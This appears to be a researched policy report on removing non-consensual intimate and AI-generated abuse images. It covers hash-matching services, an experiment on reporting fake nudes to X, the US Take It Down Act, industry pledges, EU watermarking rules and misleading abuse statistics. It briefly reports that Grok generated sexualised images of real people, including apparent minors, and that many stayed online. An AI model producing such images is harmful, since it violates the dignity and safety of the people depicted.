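Suppose the woman finds the picture her colleague made with a nudify app. To report it, she has to find the right form, identify the post and state that she did not consent. Microsoft, for example, asks for the web address and the image, confirms receipt by email and reviews the request. If the picture breaks its rules, Microsoft removes it from any of its own consumer services that host it, and removes reported links from Bing's search results worldwide. Removing a link makes the picture harder to find but doesn't take it off the site that hosts it.

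X allows adult nudity if the people involved have agreed to it. Neither a filter nor a moderator can tell from a picture whether they did, so the moderator has to believe the complaint or ask for proof.

Victims do most of the work of getting images removed. Qiwei Li, who led the X study, describes the steps in an interview with Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. Victims have to search for the images, document them, report them and check the results, then start again when an image appears on another site. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study of survivors' experiences, also led by Li, which found that platforms' reporting processes were often opaque, hostile and ineffective.

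### How the fingerprint databases work

PhotoDNA, which platforms use against known CSAM, works in four steps:

1. Somebody, such as a moderator or a child-protection analyst, identifies an abuse image.
2. Software computes the image's fingerprint and stores it in a database.
3. When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its fingerprint and compares it with the database before the post becomes public.
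4. If the two fingerprints match closely enough, the platform blocks the upload.

To use StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs, an adult victim opens a case and selects the image on their own phone or computer, which computes the image's fingerprint. StopNCII sends the fingerprint to its partner companies, which search for matches. According to Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing*, a partner removes a match only if the image breaks its own content rules, so one company may delete an image that another leaves up.

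Take It Down, a service from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), does much the same for sexual images of people under 18. The young person selects the picture, the device computes the fingerprint, and NCMEC adds it to a list that participating platforms can check. The service is separate from the US Take It Down Act, and platforms join voluntarily.

### Why a new image gets through

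All three systems compare pictures rather than the people in them. If the man runs his colleague's photograph through the nudify app 20 times, he gets 20 different pictures, and a fingerprint of one may not match the others, so the woman would have to submit each of them. She also needs a copy of a picture to compute its fingerprint, so she can't submit one she has only heard about.

StopNCII is therefore better suited to real photographs than to deepfakes. A woman who fears that a former partner will post a photograph she once sent him still has the file and can submit its fingerprint before he posts it, but a deepfake's victim usually learns that the picture exists only after other people have seen it.

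Li and colleagues add that people can edit an image enough to get it past the matching software. The databases also have no effect on sites that don't take part, including those most devoted to this material.

Microsoft began a pilot using StopNCII's fingerprints in Bing partly because victims and experts had warned that user reports alone might not be enough. By the end of August 2024, it had acted on 268,899 images, which suggests they were right, since victims probably couldn't have found and reported that many search results one at a time. But the total doesn't measure how many people the pilot helped, because one victim's picture may appear on hundreds of pages. Google, the most popular search engine, was not a StopNCII partner when Microsoft announced the pilot, so a picture removed from Bing could still appear there.

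In May 2026 Microsoft said it had extended the matching to Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox, with human review of reported cases and a way for users to appeal. It did not give a newer total.

### Fifty nude images on X

Li and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, ran the clearest experiment on reporting in 2024. They used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial-recognition and image-search tools that the faces matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, with popular pornographic hashtags, for a total of 50 posts.

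The researchers waited at least ten days before reporting the posts, to give X a chance to act on its own. Then, posing as the women in the pictures, they reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. They reported the other 25 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to remove copied work promptly when its owner complains.

| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as a copyright violation |
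|---|---|---|
| Posts removed within 21 days | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Time until removal | – | 13 to 25 hours, about 20 on average |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

X did not respond to the nudity reports, although its policy called for immediately and permanently suspending the original poster of such material.

The test was small and covered only one platform. X also seems to have handled the copyright complaints in batches, because it removed all the pictures of the same woman within minutes of each other. The 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. If X would have batched the nudity reports too, they amount to five failures out of five. A channel that worked 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The experiment is good evidence that the nudity reporting channel doesn't usually work, but it can't rule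 out that it sometimes does.

The two kinds of report differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright complaints were longer and included a formal legal statement, while the nudity form required official identification, which does not exist for an invented woman. These differences may have made the nudity reports less likely to succeed. But when the researchers first tried a shorter copyright complaint, X asked them for more information, whereas it never replied to the nudity reports. The posts averaged about eight views each, and those in the copyright group had slightly fewer than the others, so low priority for rarely seen posts does not explain the gap either.

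X was most likely responding to the law. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't", Li told Hindi. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one company's behaviour, but it fits the critics' argument that companies neglect safeguards when doing so has no consequences for them. The case also shows that X could process a complaint and remove a picture within about a day.

Copyright is still a poor remedy for most victims. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman whose friend took the original picture may have no claim. X also gives the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image, which could endanger her if that person is a stalker or a violent former partner. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, argue that copyright law is ineffective against intimate images because it is meant to protect copyright holders.

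In a preliminary test for the X experiment, reporting one post did not lead X to remove an identical picture in another post, even if the same account had posted both.

### What stayed up after the Grok episode

The best later evidence on X comes from the sexualised pictures that Grok made around New Year 2026. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 pictures in CCDH's sample that appeared to sexualise children were still public on X on 15 January, a week after the last of the sampled images appeared. The sample is small, so the true share still public could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 38%.

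This is a poor result, because X had strong reasons to remove the content. A sexual picture of a child requires no judgment about consent, and by then Ofcom had opened its investigation and newspapers around the world were covering the story. X did not necessarily remove the other 72 pictures, because users can delete their own posts. Engadget reports that after a post was gone, anyone with the picture's direct web address could still open it. A company could therefore count a post as removed while the image stayed online.

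The five-week study of Grok by Fontana and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much abuse of real people disappeared. When the researchers tried to analyse 51,477 conversations in which Grok had made an image, the media in 1,436 were no longer available. Among the others, they confirmed 1,526 abusive ones. If the missing conversations were abusive as often as the rest, about 44 of them were, and only about 3% of the abusive images had gone:

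44 / (44 + 1,526) ≈ 3%.

Even if every missing conversation was abusive, the share that had come down rises only to 48%, so more than half of the abusive images were still up when the researchers looked. Some may have come down later, and the study can't show how many anyone had reported.

X's data could better show whether reports get abusive content removed, but the company has refused to share it with researchers. It turned down a request from Fontana and colleagues in late 2025, and another from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that summer. At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch also reported a post advertising nudify tools, and X replied that the post broke no rules. One post isn't enough to show how X usually decides, but this was an easy case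 because the post openly invited readers to see women they knew without clothes.

### The 48-hour duty

The Take It Down Act gives legal force to reports of intimate images, whether photographed or AI-made. In the 2024 experiment, only copyright complaints had that force. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to request removal. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, they must take down the image and any identical copies they know of (US Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). A valid request includes a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person in it did not consent, and contact details.

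A platform that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) also suggests that companies number each request and update victims on its progress, which would end the kind of silence that Li and colleagues encountered.

The penalty is large compared with the cost of reviewing a request. If a review costs a platform $10, ignoring requests would be more expensive than reviewing them even if the FTC penalised only about one in 5,300 ignored requests. But the penalty will deter platforms only if they believe the FTC will impose it.

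The Act is weaker on copies of a reported image. Platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, but nobody yet knows what this means, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Another picture generated from the same photograph is not an identical copy, so a woman with 20 different fake nudes of herself might have to file 20 requests.

Removal within 48 hours will also often come too late to stop the first wave of viewers. Li and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags faded after 17 hours. The 48 hours begin only when the victim files a valid request, which may be weeks after the picture appeared. Removal can still prevent an employer from finding the picture a year later.

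### Whether platforms comply

Indicator checked 16 platforms and apps three times in the week before the deadline. By 19 May it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five, it found no form for people without an account, although two of these said they would provide one from that day. Victims may need such a form because they may not use the service where their pictures are circulating. Some forms were hard to find even for users. The social network Bluesky, for example, put the option under "Adult content".

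Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that when victims search the web for official forms, advertisements for paid removal services can push those forms down the results. She also found that some of these services do not specialise in deepfakes.

A reporting form is evidence that a platform has adopted the measure, but it doesn't show that the platform removes what people report. X also had a form in 2024. Meta told Indicator that it had complied with the Act for several months before the deadline, but outsiders can't check this without removal times and rejection rates. Even full compliance wouldn't remove pictures that people share through disappearing messages in private groups, because victims can't see them to report them.

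The FTC has acted quickly, at least in issuing warnings and inviting complaints. Before the deadline, it wrote to 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May it opened a website where victims can complain about platforms. A day later it sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its template for these letters, the FTC accuses the sites of offering no way to request removal, but says this is not a formal finding that they broke the law.

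Prosecutors have also used the Act's criminal provisions. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the law, describes the first seizures of website domains under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. These actions can stop individual offenders and sites, but they do not show whether large platforms respond to ordinary victims within 48 hours.

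In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had not responded in time (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Their complaints could help the agency choose which platforms to investigate. Like any complaint count, though, the number of complaints is an incomplete measure of compliance, because many victims will never have heard of the reporting website.

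Fontana and colleagues mention a study of three forums where people make sexual deepfakes, which found that activity did not fall after a new US law. The study appeared in February 2026, before the law's removal duty began, so it could not measure the duty's effect.

### False complaints

Requiring platforms to remove pictures quickly also helps people who want lawful pictures taken down. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Platforms have little time to decide and face large fines if they leave an abusive image up, but the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith.

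Suppose the FTC would penalise one in 100 failures to remove an abusive image, and an average post is worth $1 to the platform. Leaving up an abusive image then has an expected cost of about $531. The platform saves money by deleting any reported post with more than a one in 531 chance of being abusive, without spending anything to investigate it. These figures are invented, and they leave out the users a platform might lose by deleting lawful posts. But even if an average post were worth $50, the platform would still do best to delete some posts that are probably lawful.

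Pfefferkorn is most worried about complaints against trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech that the government dislikes. President Trump told Congress in 2025, speaking of the Take It Down Act, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, in which X faces few consequences because it is close to the administration, while companies with less political protection remove too much content.

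These are predictions, and Pfefferkorn accepts that the outcome is hard to foresee. But the X experiment gives some support to the worry about false complaints. The women who claimed copyright did not exist, and their street addresses were random. X still removed all 25 pictures and suspended all five accounts, acting quickly under legal pressure without checking who was complaining.

A fast appeal would reduce the harm from false complaints without slowing removal. A platform could hide the picture at once, ask the person who posted it for a response, and restore it if the complaint turns out to be false. A sex worker whose post was wrongly hidden might still lose several days' income, but removing a picture late does not undo the harm to a victim whose colleagues have already seen it. This is a good reason to remove first, provided that the platform checks the complaint afterwards.

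Researchers could measure both missed abuse and wrongful removal by repeating the X experiment under the new law. They would post AI-made nudes of invented women from two sets of accounts. In the first set, the woman pictured would file the complaint. In the second, the account holder would say that the picture showed her and that she had chosen to post it, and a stranger would complain in her name. A platform that removed both sets within 48 hours would be following the rule, but it would also be wrongly removing consensual posts, as Pfefferkorn predicted.

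## Whether pledges and coalitions change what companies do

In the 2024 experiment, X removed fake nudes when a copyright complaint gave it a legal reason to act, but left them up when the reports relied on its own policy. Since 2023, developers and platforms have also made formal promises to governments, child-safety groups and each other. Even if a company kept its promises, it might have done the same things without signing. To show that a pledge changed a company's conduct, researchers need to compare that conduct with what the company did before or with what similar companies did without signing.

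### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Most of the commitments cover general safety and security, but some apply directly to abusive content. The companies promised robust watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated audio and images, and tools for checking whether content came from their systems. They also promised to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children.

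The July text of the White House commitments applied only to future models more powerful than those already released, so it left out image generators that people were already using. The White House also created no system for monitoring the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Microsoft got 73%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

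The scores are rough. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. If both had said yes at random about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50%. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

Companies kept the provenance commitment best, averaging 92%, but half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and so had little to do to meet it. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. These scores show that companies had adopted marks but don't show whether the marks worked. OpenAI got a full score for provenance, yet in October 2025 the clips that developers made with its Sora model still lacked Content Credentials.

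Some other scores look too harsh or too generous. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a fund for AI education in May 2024. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

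The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed and the study did not include developers that never signed, such as Midjourney. At least some of the provenance work came first, since Microsoft and Adobe had helped found C2PA two years before the pledge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Joining may have helped, because the forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such commitments, but its six members are also large developers with plenty of staff to write safety documents. Similarly, the companies that signed in July averaged 69% and those that signed in September 45%, which Wang and colleagues suspect is because the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

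Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the business of each company that signs, and let the public verify the results. They note that the separate 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse follow some of this advice.

### The Munich elections accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to choose their leaders that year. The companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024). The original signatories included X, TikTok, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, but not Midjourney or xAI (Baker McKenzie, *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive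 Use of AI in 2024 Elections*). Seven more companies joined later.

The accord contained eight promises. Companies would develop ways to mark and detect deceptive election content, assess their own models for risks, find such content on their platforms and respond to it. They would also share what they learned with each other, tell the public about their policies, consult outside experts and support media literacy.

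A year later, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, examined the 27 companies' progress reports in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The companies had had three chances to report. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to them, and 85% replied. In September they could post an update on the accord's website, and fewer than half did. In December the Brennan Center asked them directly, and 12 answered. Only six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded every time.

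Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66% of the eight promises, although one of the eight was to be transparent with the public. Some answers were also vague. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not explain what those teams did. Google was more specific, citing, for example, a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

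These figures measure how well companies reported, which is a poor guide to what they did. A company may have kept a promise it didn't mention, or exaggerated its work in a detailed letter. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted the companies' claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information. Checking would have been difficult, because the accord had no agreed measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit. The Brennan Center had called the promises "entirely unenforceable" when the companies made them.

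The accord was also limited to the 2024 elections. Just Security reports that before Germany voted in February 2025, researchers uncovered a network of websites spreading AI-generated disinformation in a campaign linked to Russia.

### Why a quiet election year proves little

Fewer election deepfakes appeared in 2024 than many had feared. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 uses of AI they examined.

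This is what one would expect if the accord had worked. But it is also roughly what one would expect if it had done nothing. Suppose someone thought in early 2024 that the accord had a 50% chance of working. Suppose they also thought that a year without a decisive deepfake was 95% likely if it worked and 85% likely if it didn't. After such a year, they should put the chance that the accord worked at

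(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 53%.

The 85% is a guess, but there are good reasons for a high figure. Decisive deepfakes were also rare before the accord of February 2024. The fake recording in Slovakia, the fake call from "Joe Biden" and a deepfake of the leading candidate in Taiwan praising his opponents all came before it, and none is known to have changed a result. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that partisans readily believe crude fakes, deceivers had little need for the signatories' tools. Those who did want AI could use an open-weight model or a generator from a company that had not signed.

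Effects on election results are hard to measure, as the Slovak election showed, so "no direct evidence" of a changed result doesn't rule one out. Looking only at results also misses harm to candidates who win, such as Cara Hunter.

Researchers could have learned much more by giving the same deceptive election prompts to many image generators before and after the accord. Suppose the signatories' tools had refused 40% of the prompts in January 2024 and 70% in October, while other companies' tools had gone from 30% to 45%. The signatories' refusal rate would have risen by 15 percentage points more than the others', and that difference might be due to the accord. This would not be conclusive, because companies that already planned to tighten their filters may have been more willing to sign.

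### Child-safety principles and Lantern

The child-safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human are more specific than the Munich accord. For example, an auditor with access to a developer's training data could check whether the developer kept its promise not to mix images of children with adult sexual content. But the companies report on their own progress, so the public has to trust their account of how thoroughly they searched the data.

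A developer could truthfully report that it filtered its training data and still have a generator that can produce CSAM. Creţu and colleagues found that filters miss some images of children and do little to stop a persistent user. Developers' reports would be more useful if they included the share of children's images that the filter missed and, where the law allows it, the results of testing the finished model.

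An industry group called the Tech Coalition runs Lantern, a programme through which members share details such as usernames and web addresses. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses with Meta, whose investigators then removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages.

This is better evidence than a membership list, because Meta acted on information from another company. But it does not show how many of those accounts Meta would have found anyway, or whether any of them shared AI-made material. Lantern may help against people who trade AI-made abuse images, since they need accounts to do so, but not against someone who makes such images at home and never shares them.

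### Europe's marking duty and its code of practice

European law now backs some promises that companies used to make voluntarily. DLA Piper (2026) explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places two duties on providers of AI systems and two on deployers, the organisations and professionals that use them. Providers must mark their systems' output, including text, and make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and tell people when AI is used to read their emotions or sort them by biometric data.

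The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and readable across different systems, but only as far as is technically possible. According to Search Engine Journal, the cost of the work counts in deciding what is possible, and the duty does not cover source code or systems that only help with standard editing. A provider has therefore not necessarily broken the law if an expert strips its watermark.

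The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, whereas a year-long violation of California's transparency law would cost it about $1.8 million. The European duty applies to any business whose AI output reaches users in the EU, including American companies (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

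A code of practice published in June 2026 describes how to comply with the legal duty. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, those that don't sign will have to prove compliance in other ways and may get more requests for information. Signatories must accept every commitment in the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both.

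### Who signed the code

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Of the 266, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The total is a poor guide to how much AI content will carry marks, because it includes deployers that are not obvious sources of deepfakes, such as the airline Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania.

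Which large developers are on the list matters more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers, and so has Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models. Companies missing from the list in November included xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Runway, Stability AI and TikTok.

A company missing from the list may still mark its output. Adobe, for example, has done as much as any company to promote signed records, and may prefer to demonstrate compliance in its own way. The absence of xAI and Midjourney is more worrying because neither signed the White House commitments or was among the original signatories in Munich. X signed in Munich, but that pledge covered elections, so it would not have applied to the sexualised pictures that Grok posted on X two years later.

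For companies that have not signed the code, the effect of the rules depends on enforcement, which has barely begun. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that Poland's AI office opened on 28 October, and describes it as the first fully established national body for enforcing the EU's AI Act. The office can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system, and fine them. Common technical standards for the marks were still unfinished when the December deadline passed, so companies cannot always be sure which marks an inspector will accept.

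### Before and after the duty

Critics of voluntary measures predicted that companies would improve when penalties began, while supporters expected the law to change little. The dates when companies introduced marks partly support both predictions.

| Date | What the company did | Was the European duty in force? |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Microsoft began attaching Content Credentials to AI images | No |
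| 2024 | OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to DALL-E 3 images | No |
| May 2026 | OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to images | No, it was less than three months away |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI announced SynthID watermarks for audio | No, it was two days away |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic announced a text watermark for future models | Yes, for new systems |
| 5 October 2026 | OpenAI announced a text watermark for users in the EU | Yes, for new systems |
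| Early December 2026 | Anthropic listed text watermarks for all its available models, old and new | Yes, for all systems |

Large developers marked AI-generated images well before the law required it. Most companies with their own image models already did so in 2025, so the law could do little to improve on this.

Anthropic waited until August 2026 to watermark Claude's text, although the method it uses had been public since Google DeepMind published it in 2024. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed the basic idea in 2022, so a lack of technology doesn't explain the delay. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it is adding the watermark to comply with the AI Act.

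Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way yet to limit the watermark by region, so a European law has changed what people read in other countries. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company also extended the watermark to models it had launched before August, although several of these may not carry it reliably when a developer changes certain settings.

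OpenAI's case is even stronger evidence that the law made the difference. The company had held back a finished text watermark since about 2023. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. When OpenAI announced a text watermark to comply with the AI Act, it chose to turn it on by default only in the EU. Rijo reports that developers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it stays off unless they do.

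OpenAI describes the regional launch as a chance to learn from real use, and it may later extend the watermark to other countries. For now, it uses the watermark by default only where the law requires it. Because the company and the technology are the same in both places, comparing them comes close to an experiment on the law's effect.

The difference between images and text fits Harris's argument that companies neglect safeguards that cost them money. Few people stop using an image generator because it adds an invisible watermark, but a student or copywriter may well leave a chatbot that watermarks their prose. The White House commitment on watermarks covered only sound and pictures, so the companies broke no promise by leaving text unmarked. Google is a partial exception, because by 2024 it had watermarked text for some Gemini chatbot users, at least as a test, though no law required it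 to.

Comparing companies' conduct just before and just after August 2026 probably understates the law's effect. The AI Act became law in 2024, so companies had two years' notice, and some of the marking they introduced in that time may have been preparation. OpenAI's audio watermark looks like an example, since the company announced it two days before the duty began, in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The code's drafters also consulted the companies about what they could manage. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), one of the people who led the drafting says that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts, and that the threshold, discussed with major providers, is 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

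### California, and what Microsoft asked Congress for

California's AI Transparency Act, which has applied to large developers since August 2026, does not cover text. OpenAI marks images and audio worldwide but marks text by default only in the EU, which matches what the law requires in each place. The California law has had less effect on whether companies offer the free checking tools it requires. More than half of the companies that Indicator and WITNESS tested in the law's first month did not appear to offer one.

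In 2024, Microsoft asked Congress for updated laws on sexual imagery, a deepfake fraud statute and a provenance duty. Congress has largely met the first request, at least for intimate images of adults, through the Take It Down Act. It does not appear to have passed the other two by early December 2026. California and the EU, however, now impose on developers a provenance duty much like the one Microsoft wanted.

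The missing fraud statute may matter less than it seems, because American prosecutors can already charge someone who uses a cloned voice to steal money. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses. Microsoft argues that police and prosecutors, including state attorneys general, need a separate law as AI scams become more common and complex. Such a law could lead to more prosecutions, but criminals in other countries would still be hard to reach.

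Fraud has also received less attention in the pledges. The Munich accord was about elections, the principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human and the Lantern programme are about children, and the 2024 White House commitments were about sexual images. Banks and phone networks may be able to do the most for victims of voice-cloning scams, but most of them have signed none of these pledges.

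## Whether abuse has fallen or moved to tools outside the pledges

The large developers could keep every pledge while people carried on the abuse with nudify apps and models run on home computers. To find out whether that has happened, researchers need a reliable count of abuse over time and data on where users go when a tool closes. The published figures on abuse over time are poor, and those on where users go are worse.

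### Three growth rates for one year

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds CSAM online and works to get it removed. It counts AI-made material in several ways, and the counts give very different impressions of how much there was in 2025.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
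| AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | 265 times as many |
| Confirmed reports of all kinds | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |

The first row comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), with the 2024 figure calculated from the 14% rise. The second comes from the foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the last two from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

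Subtracting the videos from the totals leaves about 7,000 still pictures in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. If the IWF defined AI material the same way in both counts, the number of still pictures fell by about a third. Offenders were probably still interested, and many may have switched to video as the tools improved. Analysts may also have mistaken some of the most realistic pictures for photographs, which would lower the count of AI material. Desmarais (2026) reports that investigators find the two increasingly hard to tell apart.

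The jump in videos is far too large for such doubts to explain, and about 65% of the videos were in the most extreme category in UK law. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes AI material as a comparatively small share of what its analysts act on. The 491 reports are equivalent to about one in 640 of the year's confirmed reports.

### How Amazon's scans inflated the American figures

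In the United States, technology companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC says the tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of this 22-fold rise in a single year came from Amazon's AI division, which submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC explains that Amazon's reports came from scanning training data, collected from sources such as the public web, for known CSAM, so they are not evidence of a rise in AI-made abuse. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM. Police could not act on the reports because Amazon did not disclose where the material came from.

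In 2025 The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, and its correction a day later still described them as AI-made material and attempts to create it. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that nearly 80% of them involved no AI-generated CSAM. This became clear only months later, when Bloomberg looked into Amazon's numbers. In Bloomberg's article, republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of the CyberTipline called Amazon's volume "really an outlier". In 2024 the whole company had made only 64,195 reports.

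Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, blames a single ambiguous checkbox on the CyberTipline's form. A company might tick it to report an old photograph in training data, a new AI image, or a text prompt for one. The centre wants NCMEC to redesign the form so that companies can specify which they are reporting.

Without Amazon's share, about 400,000 reports remain, still six times the 2024 total. These also cover different kinds of activity. NCMEC lists more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in other training data, more than 30,000 of users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file, and more than 7,000 of users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. The last group, about 0.5% of the 1.5 million, is closest to what most readers would take the headline to mean.

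Amazon had promised to do this scanning when it signed the child-safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which ask developers to keep such material out of their training data. If every signatory searched as thoroughly, AI-related reports could rise by millions even if offenders' behavior did not change.

### Why more reports need not mean more abuse

The number of reports depends on three things:

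reports = incidents × share detected × share of detections reported.

Suppose there are 100,000 incidents of abuse in one year. Companies detect 10% of them and report half of those, which produces 5,000 reports. The next year incidents fall to 80,000, but better software detects 20% of them and a new law requires companies to report every incident they detect. That produces 16,000 reports, more than three times as many as the year before, even though abuse has fallen by a fifth.

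Reports can also fall while abuse increases. If abusers move from a popular chatbot to a model on their own computers, less of the abuse is detected and reported. A drop in reports from the companies that signed the pledges would therefore be weak evidence that the pledges worked.

Fraud totals are even harder to interpret. They add up losses that victims report, and a victim who paid a caller with a familiar voice may not know whether the voice was cloned by software or imitated by a person. Total losses also depend heavily on a few large thefts. The $25 million that criminals took from the company in Hong Kong equals 25,000 losses of $1,000 each. A rise or fall in reported losses therefore cannot show on its own whether safeguards on voice-cloning tools work. Banks and police could learn more by testing a random sample of recorded scam calls for synthetic voices, using the same method each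 year.

### Counts that do not depend on complaints

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said someone had made a deepfake nude of them when they were a minor. A single survey cannot show a trend, and young people can only report images they know about.

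Researchers can also search for the material themselves. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) looked up the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar content. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

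The wording covers several kinds of match. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time, about 3% of the women. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudify tool next to their biography or portrait. Other matches were old search results for material that may have been deleted or never existed. The broader figure is still useful, because a page inviting strangers to make fake nude images of a named politician is harmful even before anyone uses the tool. But to find out whether abuse is falling, researchers should repeat the same search every year and report each category separately.

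### The size of the nudify business

Estimates of traffic to nudify sites go back to 2023, but they do not count the same thing.

| Month | What the estimate covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | People who visited undressing websites | 24 million |
| October 2025 | Visits to ten of the top sites | More than 10 million |
| October 2026 | Visits to the ten most-visited sites | More than 38 million |

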